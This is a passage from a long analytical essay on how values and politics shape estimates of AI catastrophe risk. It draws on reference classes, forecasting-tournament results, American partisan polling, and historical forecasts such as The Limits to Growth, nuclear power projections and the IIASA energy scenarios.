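More than nine tenths of her estimate comes from the reference class she thinks fits least well. If she raises that class's weight to 10% and lowers the weight of consumer technologies to 65%, her estimate nearly doubles, to 5.3%. Learning more about the safety of phones would barely change her estimate.

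The weight given to each reference class should depend on empirical questions, such as whether AI can act against its users and whether people could recover from a failure. But the evidence leaves much room for judgement, so someone could easily favour the class that gives the answer they want. The blogger oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain why readers accept the comparison with electricity, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

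### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

Another problem with the historical record is that no observer can record a past extinction of their own kind. Suppose that each powerful new technology carries either a 0.1% or a 5% risk of human extinction, and that humanity has already built 20 of them. The chance of surviving all 20 is 98% at the lower risk and 36% at the higher, so our survival seems to favour the lower risk by a factor of 2.7. But anyone able to check the record will find no human extinction, whichever risk is correct, and some people conclude that our survival is no evidence of how large the risk is.

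In the philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad, fifty expert marksmen all miss a prisoner. She couldn't have observed her own death, but she should still suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, our survival is some evidence that past technologies were safe, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction. The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence also affects Ord's argument that natural risks must be low because humanity has survived 2,000 centuries.

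Optimists can partly avoid the problem by counting disasters that leave survivors. No technological accident has killed a tenth of humanity, and people would remember if one had. If such accidents are usually much more common than extinctions, their absence suggests that both are rare. This is less reassuring about AI, because a system capable of defeating humanity might not cause smaller disasters first. We can also observe the extinction of other species, so the class of more capable species is the only one in the table whose record could include the kind of event we are worried about.

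### Testing whether optimism is a forecast

Three questions can help to show whether someone's optimism is a forecast or a value. They work equally well for pessimism.

One test of whether someone's optimism or pessimism is a forecast is whether it varies between technologies, since a forecaster should expect some to turn out worse than others. Danaher makes an exception for the nuclear bomb, which few people would say began an era of hope. Andreessen's manifesto names no technology that he expects to do more harm than good. Among pessimists, Ord passes the test because his estimate of existential risk is a hundred times higher for AI than for nuclear war, while someone who expects disaster from every new invention fails it. Passing isn't conclusive, because a person's tastes can also vary between technologies, so the differences should follow how dangerous or controllable each technology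 is.

One way to tell whether someone's optimism is a forecast or a value is to check whether they say what would change it. Andreessen doesn't in his manifesto, though a manifesto is meant to rally people. Narayanan and Kapoor do in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with some of their opponents. They accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if "strong AGI" arrives and comes into use within a decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. However, they say their framework might survive if the same result came about more gradually.

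**Does the forecast change when AI capabilities are surprising?** The opponents in that joint essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Between its publication in April 2025 and that November, Kokotajlo moved his median date for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, Lifland from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen from 2031 to 2033, partly because of events in those months. Their timelines responded to evidence, but this doesn't show whether their estimates of the danger would.

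Some surprises shouldn't change a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 won them new supporters, because their argument doesn't depend on how good one model is. But it is a mistake to become more confident whatever the evidence shows. Suppose a pessimist has a credence of 30% that a model is dangerous. She will raise this to 40% if the model misbehaves in a test, but also if it behaves well, because she will then suspect it of hiding something. If she already knows she will do this, her credence should be 40% before the test. An optimist who takes both fast and slow progress as reassurance makes the same mistake.

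### How the expectation of slow change has fared

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters had assigned to the AI progress that happened.

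| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

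Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the evidence is far weaker than that, because a general improvement in language models that was faster than expected probably explains much of each result.

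The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by simply predicting no change, or by predicting that current trends would continue. Expecting slow change therefore worked well for most of the questions but badly for AI.

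AI has continued to surprise people since then. In their joint essay of November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and their opponents all expected that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. Braverman (2026) reports in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that by December 2026 AI had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, and solved problems of similar stature. The forecasters may not have meant to include mathematics in "science", but even those who expected rapid progress seem to have been too cautious.

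These results test expectations about what AI can do. They don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that society will take decades to absorb AI, since a machine can prove a theorem long before most businesses have changed how they work. They are also weak evidence about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so we can't use that accuracy to decide whose p(doom) to trust.

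Faster progress should still raise a sceptic's risk estimate if that estimate is low because she expects slow change. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will advance very fast, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it does and 0.02% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is about 0.12%, the same as the sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration. If the surprises lead her to double the chance of fast progress to 20%, her estimate rises to about 0.22%. That is still far below the concerned group's 20%, because she expects people to stay in control even if AI advances quickly.

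## Political identity as a predictor of AI risk estimates

People's politics may affect their view of AI as much as their feelings about technology do. In the United States, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, but Democrats were more worried in several polls from 2026. Neither party's moral outlook is likely to have changed much in that time, so the reversal helps test whether moral premises explain beliefs about AI risk.

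### Cultural cognition

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues proposed that people tend to judge risks in ways that fit their group's values, a tendency they call cultural cognition. They place people on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to collective responsibility. Hierarchical individualists tend to think the dangers of climate change and nuclear power are small, because large dangers would justify restrictions on industry. People who favour equality and collective responsibility are more suspicious of industry and tend to think both dangers are large.

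It can be sensible for an individual to adopt her group's opinions. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she could lose friends over an unpopular one. Knowledge doesn't necessarily correct this bias. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, Kahan and colleagues found that people who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines about climate change, perhaps because they were better at defending their group's view.

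Cultural cognition's prediction for AI is less clear. Hierarchical individualists, who are more often Republicans, might think AI is safe and want little regulation of it because large companies build it. But they might also see it as a threat to traditional morality. When YouGov asked Americans about technology in general in February and March 2026, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about its effect on moral values (75% to 63%) and less likely to be concerned about its effect on economic inequality (44% to 70%).

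A hypothesis that could explain a gap in either direction is hard to refute. But if values determine which side finds AI more threatening, that side should keep doing so as long as its values stay the same. Kahan could reply that a risk divides people only once an opinion about it becomes a sign of group membership, which can happen quickly. In that case, people would be following their group's current position, which might not come from its values.

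### How the American gap changed

The Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited, more concerned or equally both, with slightly different wording in 2021. According to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned in both 2021 and 2023. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the gap had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned.

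Since 2023, the Republican figure had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic one had risen by 5. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, the national figure fell only from 52% to 50%. It was 52% again in June 2026.

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

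Almost all of this change came from liberals. Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023, so different starting points probably don't explain the gap. If both groups had seen the same news about AI since then and interpreted it the same way, we would expect conservatives to have become more concerned too.

Opinions of AI companies also divided along party lines. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known American brands, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. But a company's reputation is a poor measure of how dangerous people think its products are, because someone could dislike OpenAI's politics and still think its models are safe.

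### What the polls measure

Many polls ask about concern, which combines probability and value. Three polls from 2026 show how much the question matters:

- 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, as Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports.
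- 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

The 27% is the closest of these to a forecast, but it is a share of voters rather than a p(doom). One party could have more voters who call extinction likely than another and still have a lower average p(doom). To compare those averages, pollsters would need to ask each voter for a number, which they rarely do. The evidence on party differences is therefore mostly about concern and about harms other than extinction.

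Partisan differences on general questions about AI risk are often small. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. When asked how risky AI will be for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans gave one of the top two ratings. Age made more difference, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 giving these ratings, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 or over.

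The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports answers to a wider range of questions. The first four rows come from June and July 2026, and the last two from February and March.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41% | 36% |
| AI's impact on jobs will be negative | 66% | 50% |
| AI's impact on personal privacy will be negative | 74% | 65% |
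| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| AI's impact on medical research will be positive | 57% | 57% |
| Worried about losing their own job or hours to AI | 35% | 21% |

The gap on AI's overall impact is small enough to be due to chance, and it didn't grow between the spring wave (7 points) and the summer wave (5 points). The largest gap is on regulation, but opinions about regulation depend on people's views of government as well as of AI.

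Other 2026 polls found larger differences. In YouGov's survey about technology, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question wasn't limited to AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans held that view in the same month.

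These figures come from different questions, so they are not evidence that the gap widened through 2026. "Too fast" is partly a moral judgement, because it depends on which risks are worth taking for AI's benefits. Favourability is an even looser measure of risk estimates. Fox News (2026) found in April that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, but people can dislike it because of data centres or bad customer service without expecting a catastrophe.

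### Party cues and moral premises

If conservative values made people fear AI in 2021, the same values should still have made them fear it in 2025. A simpler explanation for the change is that people took cues from politicians and others on their side. President Trump has embraced AI and opposed slowing it down, which may have reassured some Republicans and made some Democrats more suspicious. AI itself could also have changed in ways that offended liberal values more than conservative ones, although concerns about surveillance, job losses and machines replacing human judgement were already common in 2023.

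Anthropic fits this explanation. It makes products similar to OpenAI's, but it angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation in the Axios Harris poll differed by only one point between the parties. If Republicans liked AI companies because they valued innovation, they should also have liked Anthropic more than Democrats did. But they may have objected to its refusal on principle, because they wanted the military to have the technology.

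The party gap can reverse within one survey. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, included a question about safety tests that the federal government was already running with AI companies. Republicans supported these tests more than Democrats did (65% to 56%). On another question, which offered a choice between light-touch oversight and a formal safety review like the one for new drugs, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the review (64% to 76%). The same people answered both questions, so a change in their values can't explain the reversal. Republicans may have been keener on the tests because a Republican administration was running them, but the questions also differed in substance. A better experiment would describe the same policy to everyone and randomly vary which party is named as proposing it.

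Party cues have had limited influence so far. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats said they prioritised safety in AI over innovation. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump put safety first. Approval of Trump's handling of AI policy was 40% among Republicans and 4% among Democrats, but another 42% of Republicans weren't sure. Republican voters also hear conflicting messages because the party's populists disagree with its Silicon Valley allies about regulation.

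Parties may also differ in what they think is worth risking. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans and Democrats agree that it is important to keep AI under human control, but Republicans are more likely to prioritise economic growth and competition with China. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise a lead over other countries. A Republican and a Democrat could therefore have the same p(doom) but disagree about a pause because the Republican thinks a Chinese lead would be worse.

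Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found a similar pattern among elected local officials. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but in 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought the government should regulate it. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the figures were 84% and 68%. The parties may have disagreed about regulating AI because they disagreed about how much governments should interfere in general.

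### Changed interests and changed governments

Another explanation for the reversal is that each side's interests changed. AI has become a more immediate threat to office jobs, and young people, who lean towards the Democrats, worry about losing entry-level work. Axios reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expect AI to harm their careers and wages. In the Annenberg survey, Democrats were also more worried about their own jobs. If these worries reflect real differences in exposure, Democrats could have become concerned without cues from politicians.

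Differences in people's own exposure to AI could explain part of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on jobs, but they are a weaker explanation of the gap on extinction, which would be equally bad for people in every occupation. But a worker who fears for her job may become more pessimistic about AI in general and give gloomier answers to every question. Researchers could check by comparing Democrats and Republicans of the same age in the same occupation. If the gap remained, differences in exposure couldn't explain it.

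A change of government may also have given people a reason to revise their forecasts. A Democrat was president in 2021 and 2023, when Republicans were more concerned. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

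Suppose two voters agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without effective regulation and a 2% chance with it. The Republican thinks there is a 70% chance that the current government will regulate AI effectively, and the Democrat thinks there is a 20% chance. Their forecasts should be

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

for the Republican, and

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

for the Democrat. If the other party won the next election and their trust in the government switched, their forecasts would switch too. They wouldn't have changed their values or their beliefs about the technology.

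Party loyalty may distort respondents' trust in the government, in which case party cues would affect p(doom) indirectly. Pollsters could learn more by asking how likely a catastrophe would be if the government required strict safety tests. If the party gap were smaller on that question, much of the original gap probably came from different expectations about whether the government would act. Pollsters could also follow the same people through a change of president, since some who called themselves liberals in 2023 may use a different label now.

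### Other predictors and other countries

Party also predicts little once researchers account for people's other characteristics. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which studies psychology and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 concerns, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems. In a regression that held other characteristics constant, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The model explained only 8% of the variation in concern, and only spirituality and being a woman had notable effects. But these data predate the 2026 polls with the largest party gaps.

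People's answers may also be unstable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer waves, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. Perfectly stable opinions, measured without error, would give a correlation of 1. Cues could sway opinions this unstable, though some of the change is probably measurement error.

Evidence from other countries covers demographics more than politics. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI. Older people, women, people with less education and those who used the internet less were especially likely to be. Young people are the most worried in some American polls, so the effect of age may depend on the country or the question. American party cues can't explain opinions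 in Greece or Brazil, where about half of adults are more concerned than excited, so they probably explain who worries within the United States better than why people worry at all.

### Whether the same applies to experts

These polls provide little information about the experts whose estimates of AI risk get the most attention, and data on experts' politics are sparse. AI Impacts' surveys and the adversarial collaboration collected probabilities of catastrophe, but their published results don't break these down by political ideology. Many AI researchers also live outside the United States, so Republican and Democratic labels mean little for them.

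Experts have less need of party cues, because they can examine the evidence about AI themselves. This may not protect their judgement from their politics, since Kahan found that more knowledgeable members of the public were more divided. But in a 2016 study, Kahan and colleagues found that judges with different cultural values largely agreed about how to interpret ambiguous laws, while members of the public divided according to their values. Professional training may therefore protect people's judgement within their own subject. A p(doom) also depends on how governments, companies and voters will respond to AI. Few machine learning researchers are trained to predict those responses, so their politics could influence this part of the forecast more than the technical part.

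## What Limits to Growth and nuclear power forecasts show

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI catastrophe against the outcome, but the outcomes of many older technology forecasts are known. In the early 1970s, *The Limits to Growth* warned that economic growth would probably end in collapse, and American officials expected the United States to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000. Critics have blamed the first forecast on hostility to growth and the second on enthusiasm for nuclear power.

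### A model of the world

The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and civil servants, grew out of a meeting called by the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei in 1968. It invited a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the limits of the world system, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the work. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) described the results for general readers.

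The Limits to Growth used a computer model, World3, to follow five quantities linked by feedback loops from 1900 to 2100: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. More people have more children, and more factories produce more machines for building factories, so population and capital tend to grow exponentially. Other loops slow this growth. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate. As mines run down, extracting the same amount of metal takes more capital, which leaves less to invest elsewhere. Many of these effects take years to appear, so the model's population and industry can grow past the level the planet can support before anything stops them.

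The "standard run" assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy worked. It started with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Industry still collapsed well before 2100, and population then fell for lack of food and health services. Meadows and colleagues next added new technologies, most starting in 1975.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Shortage of resources |
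| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with extensive recycling | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect voluntary birth control instead of higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later than without it |
| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once |

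Growth ended before 2100 in every model run. Meadows and colleagues concluded that the world could avoid collapse by deliberately limiting population and capital, and that it should start soon.

### What the book predicted

*The Limits to Growth* concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if current trends continued, so its deadline is 2072. People often remember it as a failed prediction that the world would run out of resources by about now. For example, the introduction to an excerpt in German History in Documents and Images, *The Club of Rome on "The Limits to Growth"*, gives the book's conclusion as exhaustion within half a century unless people turned radically to conservation.

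The misreading probably comes from a table of minerals. If known reserves would last s years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they will last

ln(rs + 1)/r

years. Copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at the 1970 rate. With use growing by 4.6% a year, this fell to 21 years, or 48 years if the true reserves were five times as large. Both dates have passed. People have since mined more copper than the whole of the 1970 reserves, and known reserves are about three times what they were then, because companies look for more ore when they need it. But the standard run didn't use these figures, and its 250-year supply was far more generous than the table's for copper.

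It is harder to say whether the runs themselves were predictions. Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction" and left the vertical scales off their graphs so that nobody would read exact values from them. They compared the model's results to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing when or where. Yet they also made a conditional forecast, saying "with some confidence" that growth would "certainly stop within the next century" if nothing major changed.

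### One assumption about technology

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticized World2, the prototype built by the engineer Jay Forrester from which the Limits to Growth team developed World3. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had based none of its relationships on actual data, and showed that different assumptions about technology and population gave very different futures. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared individual relationships with data that reflected several influences.

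In *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex examined World3 and found that the collapse could be postponed indefinitely if technology kept improving a little every year in the sectors where the model had left out such improvement.

Total pollution is output multiplied by pollution per unit of output. Suppose output grows by 3% a year. If engineers make a single cut in pollution per unit, to a quarter of its original level, total pollution is back where it started after about 47 years and then keeps rising. If they cut it by 3% *every* year, total pollution never rises. In its runs with new technology, *The Limits to Growth* mostly assumed single improvements while industry kept growing exponentially, so growth was bound to overtake the improvements eventually, however large they were.

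The *Limits* team had reasons for this choice. New technology costs money, and pollution gets more expensive to remove as less of it remains. At one sugar factory, removing the first 30% of the organic waste cost less than $1 a pound, but at 95% each further pound cost $60. The Sussex group could answer that people had been improving technology for two centuries. Nobody in 1972 had data on how long this would continue, so each side had to use its judgement, and feelings about industrial society could most easily have affected the result here. In their reply to the Sussex critique, the *Limits* team traced the dispute partly to opposing views of humanity's place in nature. If they were right, a difference in values helped cause the disagreement over one line of a computer program.

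Meadows and colleagues pointed out that the model also contained a value judgement, because every run with new technology assumed that people should let population and capital grow until something stopped them. They attributed this value to society and didn't share it. They expected people to revise it once incomes began to fall, but didn't model the revision because they couldn't predict what form it would take.

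### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner compared the model's scenarios with 30 years of data, and later with 40, and found both times that the standard run fitted best, as *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) recounts. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with newer data. The closest fits were a scenario with twice the resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technical progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

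It is therefore misleading to say that the data have confirmed the forecast of collapse. The scenarios are similar while the world economy is growing and diverge mainly afterwards, so a good fit so far is only weak evidence of which one we are in. Meadows and colleagues had warned that each run was valid only up to the point where growth ended. But the data don't refute the book either.

Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the data more closely, changing the lifetime of industrial capital and the delay before pollution does harm more than most others. The adjusted model still produced overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, though most variables peaked higher and a few years later than before. This addresses the complaint that the original numbers were out of date, but not the Sussex group's objection to how the model represented technical progress, because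 adjusting the numbers in a set of equations can't show that the equations are right.

### A bet on five metals

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich tested one part of this dispute with a bet. Simon thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper, while Ehrlich expected a growing population to make them scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

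Simon won his bet with Ehrlich partly because of its dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, and a recession soon followed. When the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski checked other ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won in most of them. Still, the bet was a better test than most arguments about growth, because both men agreed in advance on what would count against them. But the prices of the five metals tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so the bet produced closer to one independent result than five.

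The bet between Simon and Ehrlich also tested metal prices rather than the limits to growth. Metals can become cheaper while pollution gets worse, and they can become more expensive because poor countries are getting richer, which Simon would have welcomed.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also forecast an end to great famines, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. Opponents of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since as an example of the industry's false promises. Its defenders reply that Strauss was thinking of fusion, which joins atoms, rather than fission, which splits them and powers all of today's reactors. The commission's fusion programme was secret, so he couldn't have mentioned it openly.

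*Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no evidence in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion. The speech and his staff's suggestions for it dealt with fission. A few days later, radio reporters asked him about the quotation and commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He said that the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it. In 1955, when he revealed the fusion programme, he called it a "very" long-range prospect.

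The phrase is poor evidence of what the industry believed, though. The president of one electricity company called the idea "a myth", since even with free fuel, customers would still pay most of their bill. A trade magazine called it a "delusion". Strauss had told his audience that a "serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions" and that he was speaking for himself. He seems to have understood the difference between a hope and an official forecast, but a reporter at the speech made the phrase famous, and the public heard it from the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

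### A thousand reactors

The commission's official forecasts were more sober in tone but also far too high. By the early 1970s it expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year. In 1971 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr similarly forecast more than 900,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. Actual capacity was about 98,000 megawatts, roughly a ninth of his forecast.

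The commission had a motive for optimism, because until Congress split it up in 1974, its job was to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Its staff had also spent their careers on the technology, and experts in later forecasting exercises have tended to be most optimistic about the technologies they know best.

However, much of the error needs no such explanation. American electricity use had been doubling about every ten years. Anyone who expected this to continue would have forecast an eightfold rise between 1970 and 2000, but use rose only about two and a half times. That mistake alone could make a forecast of nuclear capacity about three times too high. The remaining factor of three would then have to come from overestimating the share of electricity that reactors would supply. Construction costs rose sharply, interest rates were high, and utilities cancelled many orders. Both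 enthusiasts and anyone who extrapolated from the orders of the early 1970s might have been slow to foresee these problems.

There is also evidence that critics of growth made the same mistake. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows and colleagues used the forecast of more than 900,000 megawatts to show how much radioactive waste would accumulate, relying on the commission's figures up to 1985 and Starr's up to 2000. The forecast suited both enthusiasts, who expected abundant energy, and critics, who expected abundant waste, so neither group had much reason to ask whether it was too high. Forecasts of very rapid AI progress could escape scrutiny in the same way, since they suit both people who hope for AI's benefits and people who want to warn of its dangers.

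### The chance of an accident

In 1972, the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, to direct a study of how likely serious reactor accidents were. No commercial reactor had melted down badly enough to provide a useful record, so his team estimated how often individual pumps, valves and operators would fail and traced the combinations that could lead to disaster. The final 1975 report put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and predicted that most such accidents would kill few people or none. Its executive summary estimated that 100 reactors together were as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people or more, with a chance of about one in a million per year.

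The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the regulation of reactors, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method as a great advance. The group couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it was certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also found that the executive summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse in arguments about whether reactors were acceptable. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

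Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 to 500 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate the chance of a meltdown was only about 2%. This is some evidence that the rate was too low. But the accident released little radiation, which fits the study's claim that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. The study had also identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident.

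A desire to reassure can therefore narrow a forecast's range without changing its best estimate. If the evidence supports a range from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, someone who reports 1 in 20,000 with a narrow range keeps the same best estimate but tells the public that a risk ten times higher is hardly possible. The comparison with meteorites added to the reassurance, because few people worry about meteorites. Forecasters who are alarmed by AI can do the same by reporting 20% as if the evidence ruled out 2%.

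### Answers supplied in advance

The clearest case of assumptions being mistaken for results is the energy study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna where scientists from East and West worked together during the Cold War. The study took seven years, cost about $6.5 million and involved more than 140 scientists from 20 countries. Its leader, Wolf Häfele, had earlier directed West Germany's programme to develop fast breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained a high and a low scenario for the world's energy supply up to 2030. Its conclusions implied building a nuclear power plant every few days for 50 years.

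Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study the computer models behind these scenarios. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, reports that he could reproduce their results almost exactly with simple calculations from the analysts' inputs, without running the models. Limits on how fast each fuel could expand and an assumed order of costs largely determined the results. Keepin (1984), in *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, describes the main results as informally prescribed in data that passed through the models unchanged. He and the sociologist Brian Wynne summarised the findings in *Nature* the same year.

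Keepin also found that the large role of breeder reactors depended on a 2% cost advantage beginning 25 years in the future. The supply model chose the cheapest way to meet demand. If the closest rival to breeders costs 100, such a model builds breeders until it reaches a limit when they cost 98, but builds none when they cost 101. Nobody can forecast the cost of a power plant 25 years ahead to within 2%, so the evidence couldn't support either result.

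Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood the models, which were meant to keep many assumptions consistent across seven world regions, not to predict the future. For example, if nuclear power becomes more expensive, a quick calculation may replace it with more coal than the mines and harbours can supply. Häfele and Rogner accepted that such models switch between technologies at the slightest cost advantage, and that their solutions look trivial once found. They regarded the analysts' informal judgements between runs as a virtue.

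This is a good defence of using the models as a kind of bookkeeping, but a weaker one of the conclusions, which the study's leaders had called "robust". As with *The Limits to Growth*, the researchers said their scenarios weren't predictions and then drew firm lessons from them. Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, calls the two scenarios the most visible part of the report, so many readers probably took them for its findings.

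The choice of scenarios also mattered. Häfele and Rogner calculate that if eight billion people in 2030 each used as much energy as the average person did when the study was written, the world would need 16 terawatts. The study's low scenario had about 22 terawatts and its high scenario about 36. The study presented the two as spanning the conceivable futures, but that range excluded a future in which energy use per person stayed level. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, so the low scenario was a reasonable forecast of total demand, but reactors supply only a small part of it.

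Häfele and Rogner also claimed that the real issue was the old controversy between "hard" energy paths, which rely on large power stations, and "soft" ones, which rely on conservation and small renewable sources. Keepin had said that he took no side on nuclear or solar energy, and anyone could repeat his calculations, whatever Keepin's own preference. Häfele's background in breeder reactors may explain why a 2% advantage for breeders escaped notice, but Keepin's case doesn't depend on that explanation. Readers of a computer model of AI timelines can make the same check by testing whether a few lines of arithmetic on its inputs give the same date.

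### Forecasts meant to change what happens

The Club of Rome's executive committee wrote in *The Limits to Growth* that it wanted to warn of crises so that people could make sure the crises "do not take place". If such a warning works, the predicted disaster doesn't happen, so its absence doesn't show that the forecaster was wrong.

Stating the condition makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of collapse if people ignore her warning, a 10% chance if they act on it, and an even chance of either response. Her overall forecast is

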